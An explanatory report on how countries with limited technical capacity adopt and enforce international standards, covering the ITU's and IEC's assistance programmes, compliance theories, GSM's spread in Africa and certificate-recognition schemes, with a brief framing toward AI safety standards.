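# How countries with limited technical capacity adopt international standards, and what this implies for AI safety standards

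## What does it mean for a country to adopt a technical standard?

A technical standard is a published specification for a product, a service or a way of working. It may set the thickness of insulation in a kettle, the brightness of runway lights or the checks a crew makes before a ship sails. Following it is voluntary unless a law, a treaty or a contract makes it compulsory. International bodies have written tens of thousands of standards, mostly with experts from rich countries. They want every country to use these standards, but many have trouble doing so. A limited-capacity state is one that lacks the staff, laboratories, money or legal machinery to write, check and enforce technical standards by itself in a given field. A country can have limited capacity in one field and not in another. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2025*, Ethiopia writes its own standards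 for teff, a local grain, and adapts international ones in other areas.

Organisations in telecommunications, electrical engineering, aviation, shipping and nuclear power have worked for decades on how countries with limited technical capacity can adopt international standards. The same problem now arises for artificial intelligence, where the World Bank sees huge gaps in standards. Any AI standards that experts write will reach many governments that have nobody to test an AI system.

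### A phone charger in a small state

Suppose a shop in a small island state sells a cheap phone charger. A few millimetres of insulation inside the charger separate mains voltage from the low voltage that reaches the phone. If that barrier breaks down, the user can get a fatal shock. The International Electrotechnical Commission publishes a safety standard, IEC 62368-1, with requirements for the barrier and ways to test it. The World Bank sorts standards by function into measurement, compatibility and quality. The charger depends on all three, because a volt has to be the same everywhere, the plug has to fit the phone, and the insulation must not break down.

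The IEC text does not bind anyone on the island by itself. It becomes part of a technical regulation, a technical requirement that national law makes compulsory, if, for example, a minister signs an order banning the sale of chargers that do not meet it. Somebody must then show that a particular charger meets it through testing, inspection or certification, which are forms of conformity assessment. For example, a laboratory might apply a high voltage across the insulation to see whether it breaks down. In accreditation, an independent body examines the laboratory and confirms that its people and methods are competent. The laboratory's instruments must also be accurate, which requires metrology, the science of measurement. Specialists refer to standards, conformity assessment, accreditation and metrology together as a country's quality infrastructure.

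Rich countries usually give these jobs to separate institutions. Poorer countries often combine them because they have too few people. The World Bank reports that in 94 percent of low-income countries the national standards body also takes part in conformity assessment, and in lower-middle-income countries this work can bring in nearly 40 percent of the body's revenue. A body that depends on testing fees has a financial incentive to please the customers it assesses.

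The island can avoid building some of this through recognition, which means accepting another body's test, certificate or approval instead of repeating the work. The IEC runs a recognition scheme for electrical equipment. *Data on international standards* (Harmes-Liedtke, 2022) counted 54 member countries, 90 national certification bodies and 556 testing laboratories in it. An inspector who trusts a foreign certificate still has to check whether it applies to the particular charger being inspected.

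### Which international standards bind states

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, founded in 1947) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 1906) are networks of national standards bodies, the offices or associations that coordinate standards work in each country. The IEC handles electrical and electronic subjects and ISO most others. Their standards do not bind states, and gain legal force in a country when its legislation refers to them. However, World Trade Organization rules push governments towards using them.

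The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), an intergovernmental body founded in 1865, calls its standards Recommendations. Most are voluntary, but the World Bank's *International Standards Development Organizations* explains that a radio Recommendation becomes binding when the ITU's Radio Regulations, a treaty on the use of the radio spectrum, incorporate it by reference.

In aviation the obligation is much more direct. Members of the Chicago Convention of 1944, which established the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), agree to apply the standards in the convention's annexes. Under Article 38, a state that finds a standard impracticable may depart from it but must notify ICAO of the difference between its own practice and the standard. The annexes also contain recommended practices, which members are less strongly committed to applying.

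The International Maritime Organization (IMO) works mainly through treaties. A state that ratifies the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea accepts its technical rules and several codes that the convention makes mandatory. Amendments to most of those rules take effect on a set date unless enough parties object, so new requirements can bind a state even if its small maritime administration has not reviewed them.

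The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes nuclear safety standards that bind the Agency in its own operations and states in projects it assists, but do not otherwise bind its members. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety binds the states that join it, but its obligations are general, and it does not make the IAEA's standards compulsory.

A country bound by a standard must still find its own inspectors. The Chicago Convention, for example, places the same obligations on a state with one airline as on a state with fifty.

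### Five levels of uptake

A state can take up a standard to very different degrees. It can begin by helping to draft the standard, though few poor states do so to any extent. In a 2025 survey by the World Bank and ISO, low-income countries took part in an average of 7 percent of active ISO technical committees, compared with 84 percent for high-income countries. These averages overstate the participation of a typical low-income country. The median low-income standards body sat on three ISO or IEC committees in 2024 and sent one delegate to ISO's plenary meetings, compared with 70 committees and 58 delegates for the median high-income body. Only 13 low-income countries answered, so these figures are rough. A state can also adopt standards it did not help to write, as developing countries in the IEC's affiliate programme may do with IEC standards.

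The second level, formal adoption, means publishing an international standard as a national one or writing it into law. If the state only publishes it, the standard stays voluntary. At the third level, the standard has legal force. The charger standard now applies to every seller, including those who don't know about it.

At the fourth level, implementation, people follow the standard in practice and someone checks that they do. The fifth level is oversight that corrects failures. On the island, an official would find a bad charger, take the batch off the shelves, penalise the importer and check the next shipment. In fields with licensed operators, such as airlines, the term is safety oversight, which covers how a state licenses, inspects and corrects the operators under its authority.

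The island could easily reach the third level and stay there. Its standards office publishes the IEC text under a national number and the minister signs the order, so on paper the island's law looks the same as that of a country with a working inspectorate. But chargers still arrive in mixed containers, and a customs officer who asks for a certificate gets a photocopy and can't match it to the goods. No laboratory on the island can run the insulation test, and the office has no budget for sending samples abroad. The order gives no official the power to seize stock, and when a charger kills someone, the police record an accident.

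Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, a study of why states do or do not keep treaties, describe the same gap in legal terms. A treaty may bind states even though it is meant to change how private firms and drivers behave. A government may count as compliant once it has passed the laws and issued the decrees, but the result depends on whether it can then build a working regulator. In the charger example, the state's signature does not change the insulation.

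The levels make quite different demands:

| Level | People | Laboratories | Law | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking part in drafting | Engineers who can follow a committee for years | Not essential, though test experience helps | Membership of the international body | Fees, travel, staff time |
| Formal adoption | A standards officer and a few technical readers | None | A statute setting up a standards body | Small |
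| Legal force | Lawyers and officials who know the product | None | Power to issue technical regulations | Small |
| Implementation | Inspectors, customs staff, informed importers | An accredited laboratory at home, or a recognised one abroad | A duty to prove conformity, and rules on whose certificates count | Testing, equipment and calibration, every year |
| Oversight that corrects failures | Investigators, and managers willing to confront a firm | Results that will stand up in court | Powers to seize, recall and fine, with a right of appeal | A steady budget that does not depend on the firms under inspection |

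A country can formally adopt a standard and give it legal force without a laboratory. The expense starts with implementation, and it recurs. People are often the scarcest resource. The World Bank counts fewer than 100 accredited auditors for ISO standards in Ethiopia, compared with 12,000 in Germany.

### How to measure national capacity

Most available measures count inputs. The Global Quality Infrastructure Index, a joint project of the consultancies Mesopartner and Analyticar, ranks countries on metrology, standardisation and accreditation. Other measures count memberships, committee seats, accredited laboratories or auditors. These measures show whether a country could test a charger, but not whether anyone tests the chargers sold in its shops.

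There is much less data on use. Harmes-Liedtke, writing for Mesopartner, checked the websites of ISO, the IEC and the ITU in January 2022 and found that ISO and the ITU published no figures on national adoption. The IEC published them only for its affiliates, which are developing countries that are not full members, and some of those had adopted few or no standards even in areas crucial to their economies. He adds that adoption does not show that local industry uses a standard. The best source he could find on use was ISO's yearly survey of management system certificates, which is incomplete because it relies on certifiers to share their data. He found no figures on how many companies in each country had certified their products to international standards. Aviation has better data because ICAO audits states and scores their oversight.

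So a claim that a country "has adopted" a hundred standards is usually based on evidence about the second level, and sometimes the third. An index of quality infrastructure adds some evidence about whether the country has the means to reach the fourth.

### Three explanations for rules that stay on paper

Chayes and Chayes argue that states rarely violate treaties deliberately. More often, the treaty's language is ambiguous, the change it requires takes time, or the state lacks the capacity to comply. They assume that states generally mean to keep their agreements, and concede that nobody can prove it. Any state, however poor, can refrain from testing a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere, but to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 percent, a government has to change what power companies and motorists do. Their most telling example is the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals. Four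 years after it was signed, only about half the members had fully met the duty to report their consumption of these chemicals. Most of the others were developing countries, and a group of experts concluded that countries lacked the knowledge and technical skill to collect the data.

That is good evidence about a duty to report, since a government gains little by withholding such figures, but weaker evidence about duties that cost domestic firms money. If Chayes and Chayes are right, failures should cluster in states with few specialists, whatever those states stand to gain or lose, and help with staff, equipment and time should make failures less common.

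Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, which emphasized incentives. In their analogy, a school orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals may make no more mistakes than before, because it has switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose which agreements to make, so a high rate of compliance may only mean that the agreements ask for little. The important measure is depth of cooperation, the difference between what a treaty requires and what the state would have done without it.

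Their model has two states with high tariffs. Both gain if both cut, but each gains more by cheating while the other cuts, and the temptation to cheat grows faster than the shared benefit as the cuts get deeper. Deeper agreements therefore need heavier punishment. In their example, the threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain one beyond about 37 percent. The exact numbers depend on the parameters they chose and matter less than the direction of the relationship.

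They also point to violations by countries with plenty of capacity to comply. American, Japanese and Italian warships exceeded the limits of the Washington Naval Treaty between the world wars, and a lack of technical capacity hardly explains this. Downs (1998) later reported a correlation of 0.74 between depth and enforcement across a set of environmental agreements in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*. The correlation fits the theory but doesn't prove it, because the governments that negotiate a demanding treaty also write its enforcement clauses.

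Downs distinguishes rules that only coordinate, such as procedures for emergencies at sea, from rules that someone can gain by breaking. The charger has a rule of each kind. Its compatibility standard needs no inspector, because an importer whose plugs fit no phone sells nothing. But a manufacturer can gain by breaking the safety standard, since thinner insulation saves money and the buyer cannot see it. On this account, compatibility standards should spread almost unaided. Costly safety standards should fail, even in well-staffed states, until someone loses by ignoring them, so training alone should change little.

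Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock, who study why development reforms fail, offer a third explanation in their book *Building State Capability* (2017). In what they call isomorphic mimicry, an organisation copies the outward form of a successful one, without the parts that make it work, because outsiders reward the form. A lender or trading partner can easily check that a law and an agency exist, but it is much harder to check whether the agency inspects anything. The World Bank describes something similar, though as a warning rather than a tested finding. It advises regulators not to copy the strictest pollution standards to signal their seriousness, and expects uneven enforcement and corruption where they do. Chayes and Chayes accept that some governments have signed human rights treaties to appease a constituency, with little intention of carrying them out.

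If mimicry is the main cause, we would expect countries to pass more laws and create more agencies around the deadlines for loans and trade deals, without changing much in practice. We would also expect aid that pays for visible reforms to lead to more of them.

Suppose a donor gives the island a laboratory and trains four technicians. If the obstacle was a lack of capacity, dangerous chargers should become rarer within a few years. If the obstacle was weak incentives, the laboratory will matter only once importers lose money when a product fails a test, or the government loses something by not testing. If the island was only copying outward forms, the laboratory will be accredited and officially opened but will test very few samples.

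Real cases will be harder to interpret than this, because governments partly choose how much capacity to have. The World Bank observes that the benefits of a new laboratory may not appear before the next election. A government with no reason to test chargers won't employ anyone who can, and from outside, its lack of will looks just like a lack of means. Comparing rich states with poor ones cannot separate the two. Following the same state before and after it receives help, or before and after it faces a penalty, is more informative.

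### When the standard itself is the problem

Sometimes a state should not implement a standard, or not yet, though all three explanations assume that it should. The World Bank gives the example of dairy safety rules so strict that only large industrial producers can afford to follow them. Small farms close, prices rise and poor consumers go without. Compliance and certification can cost a firm in a low- or middle-income country as much as US$425,000. The charger standard could also be unsuitable. If the order doubles the price of a legal charger, islanders may buy smuggled ones, which nobody inspects.

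The Bank advises countries to adapt international standards while their capacity is low and to align with them as it grows. But it strongly cautions that local industry may capture the process and weaken the rules, that weak rules are hard to reverse, and that foreign buyers will not accept the local version. It therefore treats deviation as a last resort, for cases where firms cannot yet develop the ability to comply.

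Poor fit is hard to identify from implementation figures, because the other causes lower them too. How a government adopts a standard offers a partial clue. A government that has judged a standard unsuitable can change the text, set a lower tier for small firms or, in aviation, notify a difference. One that adopts the standard word for word and then ignores it has probably not made that judgment.

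## Do free standards, training and paid participation lead to use?

International standards bodies help poorer countries mainly by giving them standards documents, running courses and paying for experts to attend meetings. This help should work well if countries don't use the standards they adopt because they lack capacity, but much less well if they have little incentive to use them or adopted them to imitate other countries.

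The ITU has had a programme of this kind since 2004, when the assembly that governs its standards work passed Resolution 44, on "bridging the standardization gap" between developing and developed countries. Members have revised the text five times since. The latest version, ITU's *Resolution 44* (2024), lists five parts of the gap: voluntary standards, compulsory technical regulations, conformity assessment, skilled staff, and effective participation in the ITU's standards work.

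### What the ITU's programme offers

The resolution has an action plan with four programmes. The first helps countries take part in writing standards, with guidelines on ITU procedure, tools for joining meetings remotely, and consultants who help a government draw up a national plan. The second helps countries apply standards. ITU staff can help a country check whether its national standards agree with current ITU Recommendations, plan a test laboratory, and learn to assess whether a product complies. The third trains people through courses, internships, placements in test laboratories, teaching material for universities, and fellowships. The fourth raises money. The ITU has a separate budget line for this work and also takes voluntary contributions, including some from Japan's communications ministry.

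Suppose an engineer at a small country's telecommunications regulator wants to attend a study group, one of the committees that write ITU Recommendations. According to the ITU's *Bridging the Standardization Gap*, which describes the current programme, she can apply for a partial fellowship that covers either her travel or her daily expenses. Her employer must pay the rest. Her government must have met its financial commitments to the ITU and must approve her application. The ITU then considers her professional position, languages, leadership potential, long-term commitment and any written proposals she has submitted, and tries to spread the awards fairly across countries, regions and genders. These criteria make sense if the aim is a stable group of delegates, but they favour people who already take part in standards work, and a regulator with one overworked engineer may have nobody who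 has ever submitted a proposal.

If she gets the fellowship, she can bring her draft to an online "contribution clinic" a week or two before the deadline. At the meeting, the chair or an ITU adviser runs a session for newcomers. Human interpreters normally work only at the closing plenary, where the group makes most of its decisions. In the earlier working sessions, she has machine-translated documents and, where the meeting software allows it, automatic captions. She may also join a regional group, in which countries from one part of the world prepare joint proposals for the main study group. The ITU also encourages her government to set up a national standardization secretariat to coordinate its work at these meetings.

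This has had some effect on attendance. In Resolution 44, the ITU's members say that developing countries take part more than they used to, but often only at the final approval and implementation stages, after working groups have prepared the proposals.

A few of the ITU's projects deal directly with the use of standards. Its Digital Financial Services Security Lab tests mobile payment services against ITU security Recommendations and runs clinics for regulators in emerging economies. Through another project, more than 250 cities measure their sustainability with indicators from an ITU Recommendation. The number of cities is a much better measure of use than the number of delegates, though a city can use the indicators without becoming more sustainable.

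An early ITU study suggests why training might not be enough. *ICT Standardization Capabilities of Developing Countries* (Mauree, 2012) used an ITU questionnaire that asked some 162 countries to assess their own experts, policies and use of standards in information and communication technology (ICT). Thirty-five replied, and 33 gave enough information for a rating. Sixteen of these were on the lowest of four levels, and only China reached the highest. Burkina Faso had two experts working in ITU study groups. Burundi had no agency or budget for ICT standards, and asked for help with an agency and fellowships. Egypt had about a hundred experts, a regulator with its own test facilities, and factories making telephone switching equipment that complied with ITU Recommendations.

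Mauree gives three reasons why countries stay below the top level: private companies take little part, governments treat standards as a low priority, and money is short. Fellowships and courses ease the shortage of money, but they do much less for a government with other priorities or a country with no manufacturers that need the standards. Egypt's experts had factories and a test laboratory to work with, which two weeks in Geneva cannot provide.

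The programme's future depends partly on the ITU's Plenipotentiary Conference, which meets every four years to decide the organization's policies and budget. In November 2026, 179 member states took part in the conference in Doha. Their agreed priorities include technical assistance on resilient networks and helping developing countries build the skills to benefit from AI, according to IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026). The published list does not mention the standardization gap by name, or show whether delegates changed Resolution 123, the conference's resolution on the gap, which the action plan in Resolution 44 carries out. Delegates approved the strategic and financial plans for 2028 to 2031, according to InfoCom's Greek-language report *Η ITU θέτει προτεραιότητες για AI και ανθεκτικά δίκτυα* (2026). They also re-elected Seizo Onoe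 as head of the bureau that runs the programme, according to Business News This Week's *ITU elects members of ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board* (2026).

### Free Recommendations and the ITU's survey

The ITU used to charge for its Recommendations but made them free to download after a trial that it reported in 2007. In a technical report on how developing countries use Recommendations, ITU (2020) states that members used them more once they were free, but gives no figures. Download counts would not show whether use increased, since someone can download a document and never open it.

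The same report contains the ITU's most direct attempt to measure use. In September 2018 a study group approved a questionnaire and sent it to every member state. So few replied by the November deadline that the ITU extended it by nine months. The ITU counted 26 responses from 24 countries, although its list names only 23, most of them in Africa. Fifteen responses came from regulators, six from ministries and five from network operators, so most respondents were describing their own work.

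Over 80 percent of respondents said they referred to ITU Recommendations in their national standards, but only 17 percent found them easy to understand and 25 percent easy to access. The ITU concluded that most of the countries thought its standards costly, because only about a fifth called them "not costly". This is odd, since the documents had been free for more than ten years. The ITU suggests that respondents may have been thinking of other costs, such as an internet connection, or may not have known that the documents were free.

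These percentages are hard to interpret because the questionnaire asked people to rank possible reasons for referring to a standard, from 1 for the least appropriate to 5 for the most. A regulator that understands Recommendations well, but uses them because it trusts the ITU, might give "easy to understand" a low rank. The 17 percent may therefore partly reflect which reasons mattered most, rather than how many people struggle with the text.

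The ITU itself doubts that anyone can draw credible conclusions from 26 responses when it had expected about 190. There is a worse problem with its figures for standards from other bodies, because the main text and the summary table disagree:

| Reason for use | ITU standards | Other bodies' standards, in the text | Other bodies' standards, in the summary table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to access | 25% | 39% | 11% |
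| Not costly | 21% or 22% | 46% | 4% |
| Easy to understand | 17% | 44% | 7% |
| Trust | 55% | 32% | 32% |
| Membership | 44% | 31% | 23% |

According to the survey's text, developing countries find other bodies' standards much easier to understand than the ITU's, but according to its table, they find them harder. The ITU doesn't explain the discrepancy, so the survey isn't a reliable basis for comparing ITU standards with those of other bodies.

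The survey measured formal adoption by asking how often national standards refer to Recommendations. It did not cover whether operators follow those standards or whether anyone checks, so even a perfect sample would not have shown whether free standards, training and paid participation lead to use.

### How Zambia made international standards enforceable

The 2020 report also describes one country in detail: Zambia, which was on the lowest level in Mauree's study. The government first reviewed how far the country had adopted and used ICT standards. The telecommunications regulator (ZICTA) and the national standards bureau (ZABS) then signed a memorandum of understanding to develop standards together, around the time the ITU published its 2014 guidelines on national standardization secretariats.

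The regulator and ZABS needed each other because only national standards that ZABS has approved are enforceable in Zambia. The regulator had the expertise and the contact with operators, but it could not hold a company to an ITU Recommendation that ZABS had not approved, even though anyone could download the document for free.

The memorandum created a steering committee, which decides where the country needs standards and sets up technical committees of local experts. A technical committee usually adopts or adapts an ITU, ISO or IEC text, and writes a new standard only when no international one meets the need. ZABS then approves the standard and the government publishes it in the official gazette, after which it is enforceable.

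Suppose ZICTA wants to stop operators from selling mobile service that constantly drops calls. The committee would choose the Recommendation on measuring call quality that best fits the country's networks, then add the limits that Zambian operators must meet. According to the ITU, Zambia's experts found it difficult to choose the right Recommendation, refer to it correctly and edit it for local needs. They also had copyright problems, because permission to download a Recommendation for free doesn't include permission to copy pages into a national standard. The ITU's report proposes clear guidelines on adapting Recommendations, a named contact for questions, and a direct link to the national standards body while it is drafting.

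Zambia's experience fits the view that limited-capacity states need practical help, since the difficulties it reported were about skills and procedure. The missing step required only an agreement between two existing agencies and some experts' time. But Zambia's documented uptake reaches only legal force, the third of the five levels. The memorandum covers only "possible" joint monitoring of products and services, and the ITU does not report how many standards Zambia has gazetted, how many inspections followed, or whether any operator has paid a penalty.

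### The IEC's affiliates and ISO's action plan

The IEC cannot easily give everything away because it relies on income from selling its standards. Sales and royalties brought in CHF 17.2 million in 2025, 48 percent of its income, according to IEC's *Annual Report 2025*. Instead, it runs the Affiliate Country Programme, which had 78 affiliates in 2025, when the IEC had 89 members.

An affiliate gets a quota of free publications, the right to adopt IEC standards as national ones, online courses, and a place at the annual General Meeting. The IEC also encourages affiliates to form a national electrotechnical committee, which brings together the regulators, companies and engineers who would use the standards. For the island in the charger example, the quota could cover IEC 62368-1. The island's standards office would then have the text and the right to publish it, but it would still not have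 a laboratory.

The programme also pairs affiliates with experienced members. Five partnerships were active during 2025: Burkina Faso with France, Cabo Verde with Brazil, Saudi Arabia with China, the United Arab Emirates with the United Kingdom, and Timor-Leste with Australia. Not all affiliates are poor, as two of these five are rich Gulf states.

IEC's *Participation and engagement* describes Cabo Verde's case most fully. Brazil helped Cabo Verde to raise awareness of standards, encourage regulators to base national rules on them, and prepare to use IEC certification schemes for imported products. By the end, Cabo Verde had identified the IEC standards most relevant to it and had seen first-hand how products are tested, certified and labelled. This is useful preparation for a country that imports its electrical goods, but the IEC does not say whether Cabo Verde has since adopted those standards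 or stopped any unsafe imports.

Peru moved from affiliate to full membership of the IEC in 2017. This is a clear success for the IEC, because full members can vote on standards and take part fully in writing them, but it doesn't show whether the wiring in Peruvian homes is any safer. It is also hard to credit the move to the programme alone, because a country with a growing electrical industry might have joined without it.

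The IEC reports 16,897 "standards adopted nationally" in 2025 but does not say which countries the figure covers. It probably covers only the 78 affiliates, though the IEC has not confirmed this. That would average about 217 standards per affiliate, out of an IEC library of 12,450 publications. In 2022, Harmes-Liedtke found that the IEC published adoption figures for affiliates only. If the 2025 figure covered all 167 members and affiliates, the average would be about 101, which seems far too low because national bodies in industrial countries publish thousands of IEC-based standards.

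One small IEC project goes beyond the adoption of standards and puts them into practice. The IEC's Global Impact Fund works with a solar company in Kenya to repair installations at nine rural schools and health facilities with reused lithium batteries, following international standards throughout. The company trains local subcontractors in wiring rules and monitors the systems remotely, so a fault should show up in the data. The IEC has also commissioned an independent report, due in 2026, on the project's impact and whether it could work in other countries. The project is a much better test of standards in use than a count of adopted documents, but the whole fund spent only CHF 0.42 million in 2025, about 1 percent of the IEC's expenditure.

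ISO has an action plan for developing countries for 2026 to 2030. ISO's *World Development Report 2025 Roundtable* summarizes two panel discussions in which participants recommend the plan as a practical way to increase participation and strengthen national quality infrastructure. This recommendation is little evidence of the plan's results, because it appears in ISO's own summary and the plan is only starting. Low-income countries sit on few of ISO's committees, so there is room for more participation. Doubling that number by 2030 would show that participation had increased, but ISO would need a separate measure to show that these countries use standards more.

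### Does attending meetings lead to use?

All these programmes can be criticised for counting attendance, which can be high even where nobody uses the standards. In Resolution 44, the ITU's members ask for indicators of how effective the work is, but the only statistics they specify are on developing countries' involvement in meetings and events. They were still asking for such indicators in 2024, twenty years after the first version of the resolution. The IEC counts more than 3,500 people trained in 2025 and over 12,000 views of its webinars.

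Anthony Rutkowski, a standards consultant, made a different criticism in a 2013 CircleID article, *Minding the Gap at the ITU-T*. He argued that poor countries were being brought to the wrong meetings, because the standards people actually use come from industry groups such as 3GPP, which writes specifications for mobile networks, and the IETF, which writes internet protocols. He wanted the ITU to stop wasting developing countries' scarce resources on its own meetings, teach them where experts now write standards, and help pay for them to take part there. He also objected to advising countries to build national regulations and testing around ITU standards, because most developed countries had abandoned that approach decades earlier.

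Rutkowski exaggerates when he claims that essentially nothing in modern phones and laptops derives from ITU Recommendations. Phones play video in the H.264 format, which the ITU published jointly with ISO and the IEC, and secure websites rely on certificates in the ITU's X.509 format. But he is right that a country's interests and the ITU's can differ. The ITU argues in its 2020 report that members should refer to its standards close to 100 percent of the time, and finds it concerning that developing countries increasingly use other bodies' standards even where an ITU one exists. Using another body's standards may be a sensible choice for a country. If its networks run on equipment built to 3GPP specifications, its engineers will probably learn more from those than from the ITU's standards.

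Standards bodies reply that participation leads to use. The World Bank argues that when developing countries help write a standard, it can reflect their conditions, which encourages more of them to adopt it. This is plausible where countries don't use a standard because it suits their conditions poorly. For example, an engineer from a country with frequent power cuts might persuade a committee to allow for them. *Closing the Digital Standards Gap*, published by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, adds that countries that take little part in writing standards often end up with standards from elsewhere that they had little influence over. That is a good reason to give these countries a fair say in the rules, even if it doesn't lead to more use of the standards.

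At the start of its 2020 report, the ITU assumes that countries which take part more will also use standards more. Later it proposes increasing use first, arguing that people are keener to help write something they are going to use. Participation and use could each increase the other. But if use comes first, fellowships mostly go to countries that already had a reason to care, and attendance and use would be correlated even if the fellowships had no effect.

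To tell these apart, we would need to follow the same countries over time. Zambia, for instance, could report how many Recommendations it had turned into national standards before and after the 2014 guidelines, and how many operators its inspectors had checked against those standards. We could then compare Zambia with a similar country that has no secretariat. The ITU's survey didn't collect such data, and neither the IEC's total nor its account of Cabo Verde provides it.

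The ITU also suggests a reason for low use that has little to do with meetings. Most developing countries buy their technology from developed ones and do not tell suppliers which standards to follow, so the suppliers choose.

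## How do standards arrive through trade and imported equipment?

A mobile operator that buys a network also adopts the standard it was built to. Base stations and phones have to exchange signals in the same format, which manufacturers build into the equipment. No official in the operator's country has to read the standard, publish it or write it into law. The shipping container spread in a similar way, because a port that wants container traffic has to buy cranes that fit the boxes. The World Bank's *International Standards Proliferate, Reshaping Global Economy* (2025) suggests that the container may have done more for trade in manufactured goods than all trade deals combined.

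### Who chose GSM for Africa?

European telephone administrations began work on GSM, a digital mobile phone standard, in 1982, and the first commercial network opened in Finland in 1991. African governments had no vote on it, yet within ten years it was the dominant mobile standard in Africa. *Getting Connected* (Gebreab 2002), a World Bank study of mobile growth in 41 African countries, lists 127 wireless networks in Africa in 2001, of which 90 used GSM. The GSM networks had more than 95 percent of Africa's mobile subscribers, while GSM's share worldwide was 70 percent. Over 90 percent of African countries had mobile networks by then, compared with 18 percent in 1993.

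Mobile operators made most of the choices between standards. Private investors fully owned 60 percent of Africa's 110 mobile operators in 2001, and co-owned another 28 percent with the established telephone company. RCR Wireless' *Privatization, emphasis on GSM mark cellular markets*, a trade press article from about 1999, describes operators in Algeria and Burundi converting old analogue networks to GSM so that customers could use their phones abroad and get more services. Some governments also chose the standard. Zambia wanted a single mobile technology, so the operator Telecel had to replace its Zambian network, which used CDMA, the rival American system. Morocco received nearly US$1.1 billion for a licence that specified a GSM network.

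Gebreab notes that few Africans subscribed to the American digital systems, although these used radio spectrum more efficiently than GSM. Operators probably chose GSM because they cared more about buying from several competing suppliers and connecting to other countries' networks. Both advantages grew with each new GSM network.

Gebreab also estimated the effect of digital technology by comparing each country with itself over time, allowing for competition, regulation and other changes. Mobile growth increased by about 66 percent when a country adopted digital technology. His measure includes two American digital systems as well as GSM, so the increase can't be attributed to GSM alone. Similar studies of Central and Eastern Europe and of the whole world found no significant effect. Competition was the main driver in his results, with each extra operator adding about 57 percent to the number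 of subscribers. Having a separate telecommunications regulator did not speed up growth. In markets with three or more operators, it was associated with slower growth, perhaps because companies had captured the regulator or because it was too weak to manage competition.

So GSM spread without much help from capable regulators, as Downs's account of coordination would predict. But the equipment only guarantees the parts of a standard that it cannot work without. For example, GSM allows an operator to run a network without encrypting calls, and the phones still connect and sound the same to customers. A government that wants encryption must require it and check the network's settings, which takes engineers.

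Many people also don't use the networks available to them. According to *The Mobile Economy Africa 2026* (2026), a report by the mobile industry association GSMA, 91 percent of Africans live within reach of mobile broadband, but only 28 percent are online. GSMA blames the cost of devices, a lack of digital skills and social barriers. Newer standards arrive late as well. 3G still carried 55 percent of Sub-Saharan connections in 2022, when 4G was already dominant in other regions, according to GSMA's *Mobile Economy Sub Saharan Africa* (2023).

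The main drawback of this route is dependence on suppliers. When shipping companies rerouted vessels from the Red Sea around the Cape of Good Hope, equipment for African operators took weeks longer to arrive. GSMA reports that the delays affected network construction and tower maintenance, and that travel disruption made it harder to get support from vendors. A country can also lose a standard when the foreign firm that brought it leaves. According to the World Bank's *Leveraging Standards for Development Outcomes*, multinational companies improved energy efficiency in Indonesia, but the gains reversed after they left because the country lacked the testing capacity and enforcement systems to maintain them.

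### Why a weak administration follows the Radio Regulations

Countries did not have to ratify GSM, but a treaty, the ITU's Radio Regulations, governs the frequencies it uses. The treaty divides the radio spectrum into bands and allocates each to one or more services, such as broadcasting, aviation or mobile communication. Governments revise it at a world conference every three or four years. It does not require countries to use GSM rather than a rival standard, but it puts Europe and Africa in the same region for frequency allocation, which probably made it easier for African operators to use European equipment.

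Suppose the small island from the charger example licenses a television station on a frequency that a station in a neighbouring country already uses. The two signals interfere, and viewers on both coasts lose their picture. The island's own viewers and broadcasters will soon complain to their government, so it has a reason to follow the shared rules even without inspections or threats of penalties from other countries.

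Registration gives the island a second reason to follow the Regulations. Its administration notifies the ITU of the station's frequency, location and power. ITU staff check whether the station fits the Regulations and, for some services, whether the island has coordinated with countries that might be affected. If the notice passes, they record it in the Master International Frequency Register. Other governments must then take the station into account when they assign frequencies to their own transmitters. If a foreign station that breaks the Regulations causes harmful interference, the island can demand that the interference stop.

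A government can use a frequency in a way that departs from the Regulations only if it causes no harmful interference to stations that follow them, and it cannot claim protection from interference those stations cause. Compliance therefore gives the island a claim to protection that it could not get alone. To comply, it needs a few people who can prepare notices and investigate interference, far fewer than it would need to inspect every charger on sale.

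The Regulations still depend heavily on goodwill, because the ITU cannot fine anyone. Italian broadcasters have interfered with stations in Slovenia, Croatia and Malta for many years, despite repeated complaints. Italy has plenty of engineers, so a lack of capacity probably doesn't explain the interference. Governments also have little incentive to enforce the Regulations when a problem is purely domestic. Every transmitter is required to have a licence, but no foreign government will complain about an illegal station that disturbs only a few local listeners.

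Registration also favours countries that can act early, because in many satellite bands the first country to file gets priority. This helps countries with satellite companies and specialist staff. In some other bands, the ITU has reserved capacity for every member, but a poor country still needs someone to build and launch a satellite to use it.

### How one test report can serve many countries

The island's telecommunications regulator has to approve each new phone model before it goes on sale. A laboratory abroad has already tested samples from the manufacturer for electrical safety and measured their transmitting power, stray emissions and the radio energy a user's head would absorb. The importer gives the regulator the test report and a declaration that the phones for sale match the samples.

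An official on the island then checks four things:

1. The laboratory has accreditation for these particular tests.
2. The report covers the exact model that the importer wants to sell.
3. The laboratory used standards, and editions of them, that the island accepts.
4. The phone transmits only on frequencies that the island has opened to mobile phones.

An island's regulator approves an imported phone without testing it if the paperwork, including the test report, is in order. Its officials have to understand the report, but the island doesn't need a laboratory. Countries recognise foreign aircraft certificates for much the same reason.

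The IEC's recognition scheme, IECEE, organises this exchange for electrical products among its members. Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell one charger in ten member countries. It applies to a national certification body in one of them and sends samples to a laboratory in the scheme. The laboratory tests the samples against the IEC standard and checks any special national requirements, such as a different mains voltage. The certification body issues a certificate, which the manufacturer presents with the test report to certification bodies in the other nine countries. Those bodies can grant their own approval without repeating the tests.

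According to the IEC, the scheme had 54 member countries, 95 certification bodies and 605 testing laboratories in 2025, and issued 134,387 certificates that year. It had 49 more laboratories than in Harmes-Liedtke's 2022 count, but the same number of countries. The IEC's *Report to WTO TBT Committee* (2019) counted 2,848 IEC standards in use in the scheme. A country outside the scheme can still accept its certificates, but has no say in how members assess the laboratories.

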